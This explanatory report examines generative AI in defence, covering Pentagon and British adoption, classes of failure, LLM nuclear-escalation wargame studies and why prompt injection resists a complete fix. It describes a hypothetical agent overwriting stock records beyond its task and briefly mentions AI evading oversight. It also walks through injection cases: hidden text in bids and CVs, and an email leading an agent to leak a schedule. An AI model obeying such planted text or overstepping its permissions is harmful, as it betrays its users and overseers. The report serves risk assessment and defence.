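# Conditions for using generative AI in defence and other high-stakes work

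## Where language models are used in defence and what can go wrong

Generative AI is software that produces new text, computer code or images in response to a written request. Its most widely used form is the language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all run on language models. Armed forces now use such products every day, mostly for office work but increasingly for intelligence, planning and handling secrets. Operators of hospitals, power grids and other critical services face a similar choice about whether to use them. The debate is largely about what people should test, settle and prepare before they use a model in work where a mistake can kill people or expose secrets.

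### From prompt to output, and from output to action

A model's prompt consists of the application developer's instructions, the user's request and any accompanying documents. Software splits this text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training, uses the whole sequence to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, giving a token i with score z_i a probability of exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The program picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until it reaches an end marker or a length limit.

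No step in this loop checks the output against the facts. When a supply officer asks for the shelf life of a battery, the model produces the continuation that its training and the prompt make likely. The figure is often right, but an invented one, which engineers call a hallucination, reads just as fluently. The loop also treats the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attached documents as a single sequence of tokens, which is a risk when some of the documents come from strangers.

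A language model's training data stops at some date and seldom includes an army's internal regulations. Developers fill the gap with retrieval. They split the relevant documents into passages and compute a list of numbers for each, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a user asks a question, software computes a list for it too, finds the passages with the most similar lists and adds them to the prompt, without changing the model itself. The US Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, appears to work this way. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, it draws on a curated collection of approved Army procedures, and recruiters ask it which waiver an applicant needs.

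When the US Department of Defense (called the War Department in its own press releases since September 2025) opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial models, it claimed that retrieval and grounding in Google Search results would make outputs reliable and dramatically reduce hallucination (War Department, 2025). Retrieval can help, because a model with the right passage in its prompt has fewer gaps to fill. But the search has to find the right passage, the output has to follow it, and a web page may be wrong, since anybody can write one. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members objected early on that search results, mixed in by default, could corrupt the answers.

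An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, since the model itself only produces text. In the prompt, the developer lists tools such as a parts database search, an e-mail function and a form for changing records, and gives the format for calling each one. When the model outputs a call in that format, an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The model continues from the longer prompt, and may make further calls, until it gives a final answer.

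Agents save time on long jobs, but their mistakes accumulate over the many steps. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has only about a 60% chance of completing fifty steps without a mistake, if the errors are independent. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, claimed in November 2026 that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported. The figure comes from the head of the team that built the agent, and it doesn't measure how often the faster work was wrong.

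### Present use

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Gemini for Government. According to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), anyone with the department's common access card and access to its unclassified network could use it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole workforce to log in and build the tool into their work immediately. The portal displays a reminder to double-check everything it provides.

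ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that ChatGPT first went through months of security testing. A former defence official who had taken part in such tests told Nextgov that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. The department intends to use ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials from OpenAI and the department said they did not want models on the portal used in combat.

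Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly, though the published figures are not quite consistent. The portal passed one million users within two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. On 22 September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said it had 1.7 million users among the department's 3 million personnel, with about half a million using generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day or so later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a larger number from another senior official. Mazol's figure was probably out of date, since Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, had already given 1.7 million at a conference covered in early July (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

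Counts of agents vary even more. Edwards reported more than 100,000 custom agents on the portal, but two months earlier the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* had put the number at "hundreds of thousands". Neither count shows how many agents can alter a record rather than only draft text, which would be more useful for assessing risk.

The department also wants these models on its classified networks, which staff use for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters, reports that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told company executives in February 2026 that the military wanted models at every classification level, and that officials pressed for them without the usual restrictions on use. In May the department announced agreements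 with eight firms, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, covering its Impact Level 6 and 7 environments. Level 6 holds information up to secret and Level 7 holds highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). In September, Mazol still described extending frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as a future step.

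Language models have evidently already been used in combat-related work. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, head of the British armed forces, said in June 2026 that Claude had been central to American campaign planning in Iran and had allowed faster identification of targets, according to the UK government's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026). He was an ally arguing for adoption, so his remark is better evidence that Claude was used than that it worked well. In June the department also launched Agent Network, a project to shorten the time between an intelligence discovery and a commander's decision in battle management and targeting.

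On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI-aided Air Force tools for deciding how secret a piece of information is. The first small deployment is due within 180 days, by early April 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If the pilot succeeds, the system is to become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the department did not immediately answer questions about which models the pilot would involve.

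Britain has moved later, and its official announcements mostly concern AI in general rather than language models specifically. In June 2026 the government set up the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID), which reports directly to Knighton. Its first problems include processing intelligence data quickly enough to support operational decisions and bringing AI into military planning, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. On 2 December ministers announced that the British company Arondite would help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, including in difficult conditions at the front. The work is part of a £180 million procurement programme described in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

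### Four kinds of failure

Sorting failures by cause is useful because a measure that works against one kind may do nothing against another.

An honest error is a wrong output that nobody intended. For example, a classification tool might give too low a marking to a document that reveals the range of a new sensor, and the document might then go to a dozen partner countries. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that sensitive information could go out under the wrong marking without anyone catching it, possibly at a faster rate than before. The people who classify documents today also make many mistakes. The Air Force complained in August of high error rates and frequent over-classification, and Wallin thought that automation could reduce some of this. But an automated error can spread further, because a single authoritative system repeats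 its misreading of a rule wherever the rule applies, not just in the documents that one official handles.

Manipulation requires an adversary. Suppose a contracting officer asks a model to compare ten bids, and one bidder has hidden an instruction to rank its bid first, in white text on a white page. This technique is called prompt injection, which means using text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk because a model may summarise 999 ordinary bids out of 1,000 correctly and still fail on the one written by a hostile supplier, who chooses the wording and can keep trying until something works.

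Leakage means that information reaches someone who has no right to it, and it can happen even when every answer is correct. In a hypothetical military case reported by MeriTalk, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described an organisation that lets an AI system read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Somebody asks which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of the force's weak points that no single document contained, so nobody had given it a security marking. Lee sells security products and has a reason to stress the danger, but Wallin, who has no such interest, made a closely related point about the classification pilot. An adversary can piece together something sensitive from scraps of declassified data, and faster release would supply more of them.

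The remaining risk is that a model does more than it was authorised to do. OpenAI suggested to Nextgov that military logisticians could use ChatGPT to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. Suppose an agent doing this has permission to write to the stock database. Told to list the discrepancies, it could instead remove them by overwriting the stock figures to match the workshop log. The harm would come from a permission that the task did not require, without any adversary or leak. The National Security Agency checks whether a model could escape its environment, even for an office tool, which suggests that the department considers this kind of overreach plausible. Lawrence discussed the classification pilot alongside several recent incidents in which AI had evaded human oversight.

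A single incident can involve more than one kind of failure. A sentence hidden in an incoming e-mail might lead an agent to forward a deployment schedule to an outside address, which combines manipulation, leakage and unauthorised action. Defenders could intervene at several points, by removing the sentence before the model reads it, denying the agent access to the schedule, or blocking messages to outside addresses regardless of what the model outputs.

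### Three questions to settle

The measures that people propose against these failures concern whether the system works, who decides about it, and what happens when it fails.

Assurance means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated setting. It therefore depends heavily on that use and setting. All three products on GenAI.mil hold clearance at Impact Level 5, which Vincent explains is for environments that store and process sensitive unclassified data. This clearance is good evidence that the data are in a protected place, but it is no evidence that a summary of a maintenance contract will be accurate or that a hidden instruction in the contract will have no effect.

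A system needs an authority to operate before staff may use it, and gathering the evidence takes time. Stanley fairly complained, as Edwards reported, that the process can take up to two years, long enough for a model to be outdated by the time it is approved. The department is therefore trying out agents that do parts of the compliance work. These could save experts some typing, but they could also fill the file with fluent text that no expert has checked, making approval faster and less meaningful.

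Governance settles who may approve, use, change and stop a system, and who answers for it. Taskforce RAID shows how pressure for speed affects governance. The British government exempted it from standard financial and procedural controls, while promising strict policies, assurance processes and a new expert advisory group. How far these promises make up for the exemptions depends on whether anyone outside the taskforce can halt a deployment. In November 2026, a freedom of information request brought a more ordinary gap to light. According to Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, the Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. Even if every member of staff checks carefully, the ministry would have trouble finding the affected documents if a model turned out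 to have a consistent fault.

Resilience is the ability to keep working, notice harm and recover when a system fails, is attacked or becomes unavailable. Half a million people use generative AI almost daily and will notice if it stops. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs connectivity and computing power, and Harper reports that Stanley told a conference the department lacks the computing capacity for even its present ambitions. A supplier can also drop out, as Anthropic did in 2026 after a dispute with the department over permitted uses. Having three models on one portal gives some protection against losing a supplier, but less than it seems to if nobody has tried the second model on the same task, or if the staff who once did the task by hand have moved on.

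## What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when a wrong output, or one an enemy has manipulated, can do grave harm before anyone stops it. A sergeant can ask the same chatbot to shorten a parking notice or to check the dose of a painkiller, and an invented figure matters far more in the answer about the dose. How much testing, supervision and spare capacity a system needs therefore depends on what people use it for.

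The stakes of a use depend on how much harm a failure could cause, while risk also depends on how often the model fails. A better model lowers the risk of checking a dose with AI, but not the stakes. An organisation can therefore rate the stakes of a use before it picks a product, and a supplier's accuracy figures are no reason to lower that rating.

### Five features of a use

Severity is the worst harm that could plausibly follow from an error, measured in lives, injuries, lost equipment or secrets given away. Typical harm is a poor measure of severity because most errors do no damage, even in grave work. For example, an error in translating a captured message might only garble a greeting, but it could also change a place name and send a patrol to the wrong village.

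Reversibility concerns what people can still put right afterwards, and how hard that is. A clerk can correct a pay record next month, but nobody can undo an air strike. A false report falls between the two, because headquarters can withdraw it but some readers will already have acted on it.

The time available to catch an error runs from the output to the point when harm becomes unavoidable. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a case in which a few minutes were enough. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was mistakenly sent beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and American air-defence aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, and commanders recalled the aircraft. It also helped that the response could be reversed. Time is only useful if somebody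 is checking, however, because an error can sit in a file for a year without anyone noticing it.

Average accuracy is a poor guide when there is an adversary. Mistakes in ordinary work are more or less random, but a hostile author, such as a bidder who hides an instruction in a bid, can aim for the most harmful one.

Authority is the extent to which an output determines what happens next. It is low when a user treats a draft as one source among several, higher when an office accepts the output as its official record, and complete when a machine carries it out as a command. An output labelled "advisory" still has great authority if the reader lacks the time or sources to question it, and people's tendency to rely on machine advice increases that authority.

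A use that cannot cause severe harm is low-stakes, whatever its other features. If severe harm is possible, a single bad feature among the other four can be enough to make the use high-stakes. Scoring the features and adding up the points would therefore be a mistake.

Classification markings and the Pentagon's impact levels are about protecting data. Secrecy makes a leak more severe, but it doesn't make a wrong answer more harmful. Suppose a historian with the right clearance searches a secret archive for reports on a 1980s exercise. If the tool misses one, she can search again, so the stakes are low as long as the tool shows her only what she may see and can send nothing outside the archive's secure system. A wrong answer can kill when a medic asks an unclassified chatbot how much morphine to give a wounded soldier, even though no secret data are involved.

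### Five cases

The table applies the features to five uses. Its entries are judgements about typical conditions, and any of them can change with the setting.

| Use | Worst plausible harm | Can people undo it? | Time to catch an error | Adversary | Authority of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of personnel policy | Wrongful refusal, delay | Usually | Days or weeks | Unlikely in a closed, approved collection | Low if the user opens the regulation |
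| Translation of captured messages | Deaths, if an attack rests on it | Only until someone acts | Minutes to weeks | Yes: the enemy wrote the text | High if the reader doesn't know the language |
| Target nomination | Deaths of civilians or friendly troops | No | Minutes to days | Yes: decoys, concealment, planted reports | Formally a proposal |
| Control of industrial equipment | Explosion, flood, toxic release | Often not | Seconds to hours | Possible, including hostile states | Complete if the output moves a valve |
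| Advice on a patient's treatment | Death or lasting injury | Sometimes | Minutes to months | Rare | Depends on who acts on it |

Policy search has the lowest stakes of the five uses, but its errors can still do harm. If the chatbot wrongly tells a recruiter that no waiver exists for an applicant's old knee injury, the applicant goes home and nobody finds the mistake. The recruiter can easily prevent this by checking the regulation.

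That remedy is missing in translation, which looks like clerical work and is probably the use people are most likely to underrate. Readers who need the tool can't read the original, so they can judge only whether the English sounds sensible, and language models almost always produce English that does. The enemy may also have written the message to be intercepted, or put text in it to steer a model. Using the same tool to translate a foreign railway timetable is low-stakes.

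Nominating a target means proposing a person or an object for attack. A commander makes the decision, but the output still shapes it because he decides only about the targets on the list. He won't learn from the list that the building next door houses a clinic, or that the software left out a more important site. Knighton praised Claude for allowing faster identification of targets, but part of the time such a tool saves may be time in which somebody would have caught an error.

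Treatment advice can be high-stakes even without an adversary. The output's authority also varies more here than in other uses. A hospital pharmacist who checks every proposed dose against the patient's record has a good chance of stopping a tenfold error, while a patient who asks the same question at home and follows the answer without checking it has no chance of doing so.

Control of equipment has the shortest warning, and it is also the case on which security agencies have taken the clearest position.

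### Language models in industrial plant

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment in places such as dams, chemical works and power stations. The main official guidance on AI in such places is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

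The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments. Safety here means protecting people and property from a physical process. The agencies' reason is that the models are not reliable enough. A model can fabricate plausible data, and an operator who believes a false reading may run the plant in an unsafe condition. The agencies also list prompt injection as a security risk of such systems.

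They accept some uses of language models. They sort uses by a standard hierarchy that runs from sensors and valves at level 0 to office networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models, which learn from measurements to do things such as spot a failing bearing, typically work on the lower levels. Language models typically belong in the offices, perhaps using data exported from the plant.

Several of the recommended measures directly address the features that make a use high-stakes. To reduce the AI's authority, the agencies advise operators to limit its active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. To keep harm reversible, they recommend setting thresholds that trigger a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. To protect against an adversary, they prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system,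 so that the system doesn't need a standing connection into the plant. All of these measures are explicitly voluntary.

It is hard to say where a safety decision begins. The agencies list better maintenance schedules among the benefits of language models. Suppose a model in the planning office misreads a work order and postpones the inspection of a pressure-relief valve by six months. The valve may fail to open, even though nobody asked the model for a safety decision. A worked example in the guidance has a similar gap. It describes an AI system meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. That is right if the system only adds warnings to the usual inspections. But if the operator cuts the inspections because the system seems to work, a missed failure becomes the greater danger.

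### Advice in simulated crises

When a head of government asks a model what to do about a border clash, that use gets the worst rating on almost every feature. There is no record of how such advice turns out, so researchers rely on simulations.

The study that started the discussion used models that are now outdated. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight invented nations interacting over 14 turns, each representing a day. In each simulation, one language model played all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 runs. They gave every action a weight of 2^x − 4, where x rises from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear action, which gives weights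 of −2, 0, 4, 12, 28 and 60. A nation's escalation score for a turn is the sum of the weights of its actions.

In the neutral scenario, which began with no attacks, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Scores ended higher than they began for every model and scenario, although most of the increases were not statistically significant. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in one turn, with no pattern the researchers could predict. Nuclear actions made up around 0.2% of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The standard GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none. Rivera and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

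*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 never went beyond the threshold of tactical use and lost every game against the other models. When there was a deadline, it escalated to nuclear campaigns and final warnings and won 75% of the time. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a random accident that Payne had built into the game replaced the less severe move it had chosen.

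The newest comparable study is much less alarming. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked each resulting question five times, which produced 380,560 responses. The team comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also builds military decision systems. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of answers recommended a nuclear option, but nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

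Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because the first figure counts games and the second counts decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players deciding in each turn, or roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in a little under half the games. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the set-up: an opponent who hits back, deadlines, accidents, a rule that somebody wins, and mostly different models. So a defence ministry can't infer from either figure how often its own system would recommend a nuclear strike.

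The instability carries over better. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions that Jensen and colleagues asked. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time and didn't reduce the randomness in how the models chose tokens, so a system with tighter settings would probably vary less, but that wouldn't make it right more often. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often. An official who asks once sees a single fluent recommendation and can't tell whether another run would contradict it.

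Changing the decision-maker's country affected the results even more than adding sentences about existential threats and nuclear strikes. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap might reflect bias or real differences in doctrine, and the study can't separate the two. It also has no human answers for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with people in geopolitical simulations, and both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, so some escalation in a game is not unique to models.

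The format of a test can produce a result. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of questions with a "none of the above" option, and models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms-control answers. In all 14, the models proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list had left out. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players kept finding ways out of a border dispute until one side received an explicit objective. League and Dawson ran the game only a few times and don't claim to know the cause.

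Because of such problems, Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame using language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit, meaning a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the use is safe. He worries, among other things, that the umpire could introduce escalation. This could happen in the design of Rivera and colleagues, where GPT-3.5 described the consequences of each turn and so shaped the world to which every nation responded. Matlin would still use open-ended games to expose faults in a system, which seems the right use of this evidence. A failure in a simulation is a reason to hold a system back, but good behaviour there gives little assurance about a real crisis, where the stakes, the opponent and the wording will all differ.

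### When a summary feeds a graver decision

If generative AI is not ready to give advice in a crisis, the natural plan is to start with less demanding tasks. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Are Large Language Models Safe for Military Use?* calls querying and summarising text "lower-stakes uses", in contrast to planning and conducting operations, and considers an army well suited to them because it has large archives and standardised language. Starting with such uses has considerable merit, because staff learn how the tool fails while its failures do little harm, and an organisation with no experience of using a model for simple tasks, such as travel claims, will not judge it well on harder ones.

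Even a summary can be high-stakes, because it may be reused without its original context. Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical example from a military exercise: one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label marking the strike as part of an exercise is lost in the process, so the receiving officer sees three consistent products that all come from the same invented strike.

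The same thing can happen outside an exercise. Suppose soldiers capture a phone with 400 messages on it, and in one of them the owner tells a cousin that "the guests", a displaced family, "may move to the old mill on Thursday". One model translates the message correctly, but another condenses all 400 into a one-page summary that drops the "may" and turns the guests into a group: "group to occupy old mill from Thursday". That evening's intelligence brief repeats the line. On Wednesday a targeting officer asks an AI assistant which buildings the enemy is about to use. It retrieves both the summary and the brief and lists the mill with two sources, and the commander has an hour to decide.

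Suppose that before any report, the officer put the chance that the mill was a military site at one in five, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report like this is four times as likely to appear if the site is military as if it isn't. One report multiplies the odds by four and makes them even, a 50% chance. A second, independent report would raise them to 4 to 1, or 80%. But the brief copied the page, so it adds no information and the chance is still 50%. Even 50% is too high, because the page had already left out the word "may".

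Every step in this chain before the target list was translation, summary or search. No single error was dramatic, and a reviewer who saw only the summary would probably have passed it. The summary was high-stakes because it fed into the target list.

Taken to the limit, this objection would forbid almost any use of generative AI, since nearly any memo can feed into a later decision. Human staff also drop a "may" when they shorten a text, though a tool that tends to do this will repeat the error for every headquarters that uses it.

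A workable rule is to rate a use by the most serious decision its output can affect without anyone checking the original. The recruiter's policy search stays low-stakes because its output goes no further than one applicant's file. The summary of captured messages is high-stakes unless targeting staff must open the original message and have a linguist read it before they nominate the mill as a target. To make that check possible, every line in a summary must keep a link to its source, even when the line is copied into another document. Eurasia Review recommends testing this by deliberately introducing faults. A headquarters could plant a false message with an exercise label in its own system and check whether the label is still there when the mill appears on the target list.

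## Why prompt injection may never be fully fixed

Security researchers named prompt injection in 2022, and nobody has yet found a complete fix for tricks like the bidder's hidden white text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suspects there may never be one.

### Injection and jailbreaking

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model himself. A visitor to a recruiting website, for example, might type a message that makes its chatbot ignore the developer's instructions and promise him an enlistment bonus. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system, so he leaves his text where the model will read it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter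 cannot see the line, but it enters the prompt with the rest of the CV, and the model may act on it.

Jailbreaking is an attempt by the user to get round the model's own rules, for instance to obtain bomb-making advice that its maker trained it to refuse. The CV case is different because the user is the victim. Freestone notes in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* that some writers treat prompt injection as a type of jailbreaking, while others treat jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The Australian Army Research Centre, which published his paper, takes the first view in a shorter article. It is useful to keep the two terms separate because an army can train its own staff and punish those who misuse a chatbot, but it can't do either to the author of a captured document.

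*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, still puts prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications. The limited number of incidents is weak reassurance, because a recruiter misled by a hidden line in a CV sees only a high score and has nothing to report.

### Why the cure for databases doesn't carry over

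David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote his article in December 2025 for security professionals who think prompt injection is a new form of SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to databases. SQL injection exploits websites that, for example, look up a surname by pasting whatever a visitor types into an SQL command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database may run it, which may let the visitor read or change every record.

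Databases can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank where the surname belongs, and the database works out what the command does. It then treats the surname only as a value to compare with its table entries, so nothing in the surname can change the command. David C's argument assumes that this works because a database handles commands and values differently, which lets software enforce a boundary between them.

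He then argues that a language model has no such boundary. It receives both the recruiter's request and the CV as tokens, and only predicts the next one. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, or mark which part of the prompt is data, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between the two. He concludes that developers can make attacks rarer and less harmful, but that it is "very possible" they will never eliminate them as they can in databases. This is a firmer view than the NCSC took in an earlier warning, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Issues Cyber Warning Over AI Chatbots*, when it said only that there were no surefire mitigations yet.

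The claim about next-token prediction needs more support than David C gives it. A model that predicts the next token could in principle still learn to treat two kinds of text differently, for example by never treating anything in a CV as an instruction. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives direct evidence of what models actually learn. Chat software tags each part of a prompt to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web search. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal numbers, which tag a passage had. When they tested the classifier on text that sounded like a user's request but carried a tool's tag, it mostly identified the text as the user's.

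So the model's internal representation of who is speaking depended more on style than on the tag, and an attacker can choose his style. Greater confusion also predicted more successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest measured confusion to 70% at the highest. These results support David C's claim for the models that Ye and colleagues tested, but not for every possible model.

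*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives another reason developers can't simply copy the solution used for databases. A parameterised query relies on SQL's grammar to set the command's structure in advance, and ordinary language has no such grammar.

### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C suggests that developers stop treating prompt injection as a form of code injection and regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. For example, suppose a print service can write to any file on a disk. A clerk without access to the payroll file could overwrite it by naming it as the destination for a print log. Engineers can fix this by making the service check whether the clerk has permission to write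 to that file. The check works because the service can identify who made the request.

A model that reads CVs and can also search personnel records is harder to fix. When it outputs a search for the interview panel's home addresses, ordinary software can detect the search but can't determine from it whether the recruiter's request or a line in the CV caused it. David C therefore puts more trust in safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He adds that a language model may not be suitable for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

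If prompt injection can't be fully fixed, generative AI is unsuitable for some uses but not others. A hidden instruction in a CV might get a weak candidate an interview, but the panel would probably notice the weakness, and most offices could tolerate that. The same failure rate would be intolerable in a system that reads intercepted messages and passes coordinates to a weapon without a check.

### A claimed proof

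Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further than David C. They claim to prove that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented inside models that process instructions and data together. They count prevention as perfect only if decisions such as refusing a request or using a tool never depend on how untrusted text is worded or encoded, though they may depend on what it means.

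The proof starts with a detector that tries to tell trusted from untrusted text using the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. If both kinds of text are equally common, even the best possible detector makes an error with probability ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both kinds produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, the best detector would still be wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues then note that untrusted text must influence the output, since a model that ignored the CV couldn't score it. They add that the same message can be worded in endless ways, while training covers only a finite number, and conclude that no defence that works purely inside the model can guarantee correct decisions for every wording.

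This result is weaker than it sounds. Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's deeper layers. They compared the two in one small model, but used system prompts as the trusted text and ordinary chat messages as the untrusted text, so the measurement mixes differences in source with differences in content. Their point about training shows that developers can't certify every wording from examples, but not that a successful attack exists or that anyone could find it. The researchers also tried five known attack techniques on two small models, and both models refused every time.

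The missing guarantee still matters in defence because an adversary will look for wordings that nobody tested. Even if a model resisted 10,000 sample attacks, its supplier can't infer that it will resist those.

### Ordinary language as a medium for orders

Freestone reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of ordinary language. He argues that it evolved among people who partly cooperated and partly competed, so people use it to deceive as well as to inform. It is full of ambiguity, and listeners need context to fill the gaps. In a programming language, by contrast, each expression has one meaning and the programmer must state everything the computer needs. From the 1960s, programmers hoped to instruct computers in plain English, and Freestone thinks they failed because English is ambiguous and depends on context.

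Armies have had the same trouble with orders given to people. Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade, which followed a vague order. Armed forces now use phonetic alphabets, have the receiver read a radio message back, and give orders under fixed headings such as situation, mission and execution. The Australian Army Research Centre finds it ironic that an army that has worked hard to constrain its language would adopt the least constrained software yet devised. Freestone expects models to improve, but he doesn't expect the language people use to command them to improve. He recommends using models only for low-stakes work and barring agents from issuing orders.

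Freestone's argument about ambiguity explains well why an agent told to book a flight for "next Wednesday" might choose the wrong week, but it doesn't explain prompt injection. The hidden line in the CV is unambiguous, and attackers injected commands into SQL for years even though it is far less ambiguous than English. His argument does explain why the fix for databases doesn't work for prompt injection, since that fix depended on a strict grammar.

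Military protocol also has a lesson that Freestone doesn't develop. Reading back an order catches a misheard word but not a forged order, so armies also authenticate the sender. Present models have no reliable way to authenticate each sentence in a prompt. Freestone's advice to give users a structured format for their prompts doesn't protect against forgery either, because in an indirect injection the user isn't the attacker. He also lists translation among the low-stakes tasks, at least in its immediate effects, but this understates the risk when the enemy wrote the text.

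### Three objections

Armies employ people even though people also fall for false instructions. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe a swindler who posed as a police officer on the phone and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. But they argue that people have several layers of defence, including instinct, social norms and workplace procedures, and tend to stop when something feels wrong, a reflex that language models lack. This is plausible, though the evidence is thin. Freestone also predicts that people are harder to persuade than current models, but acknowledges that the research doesn't compare the two directly.

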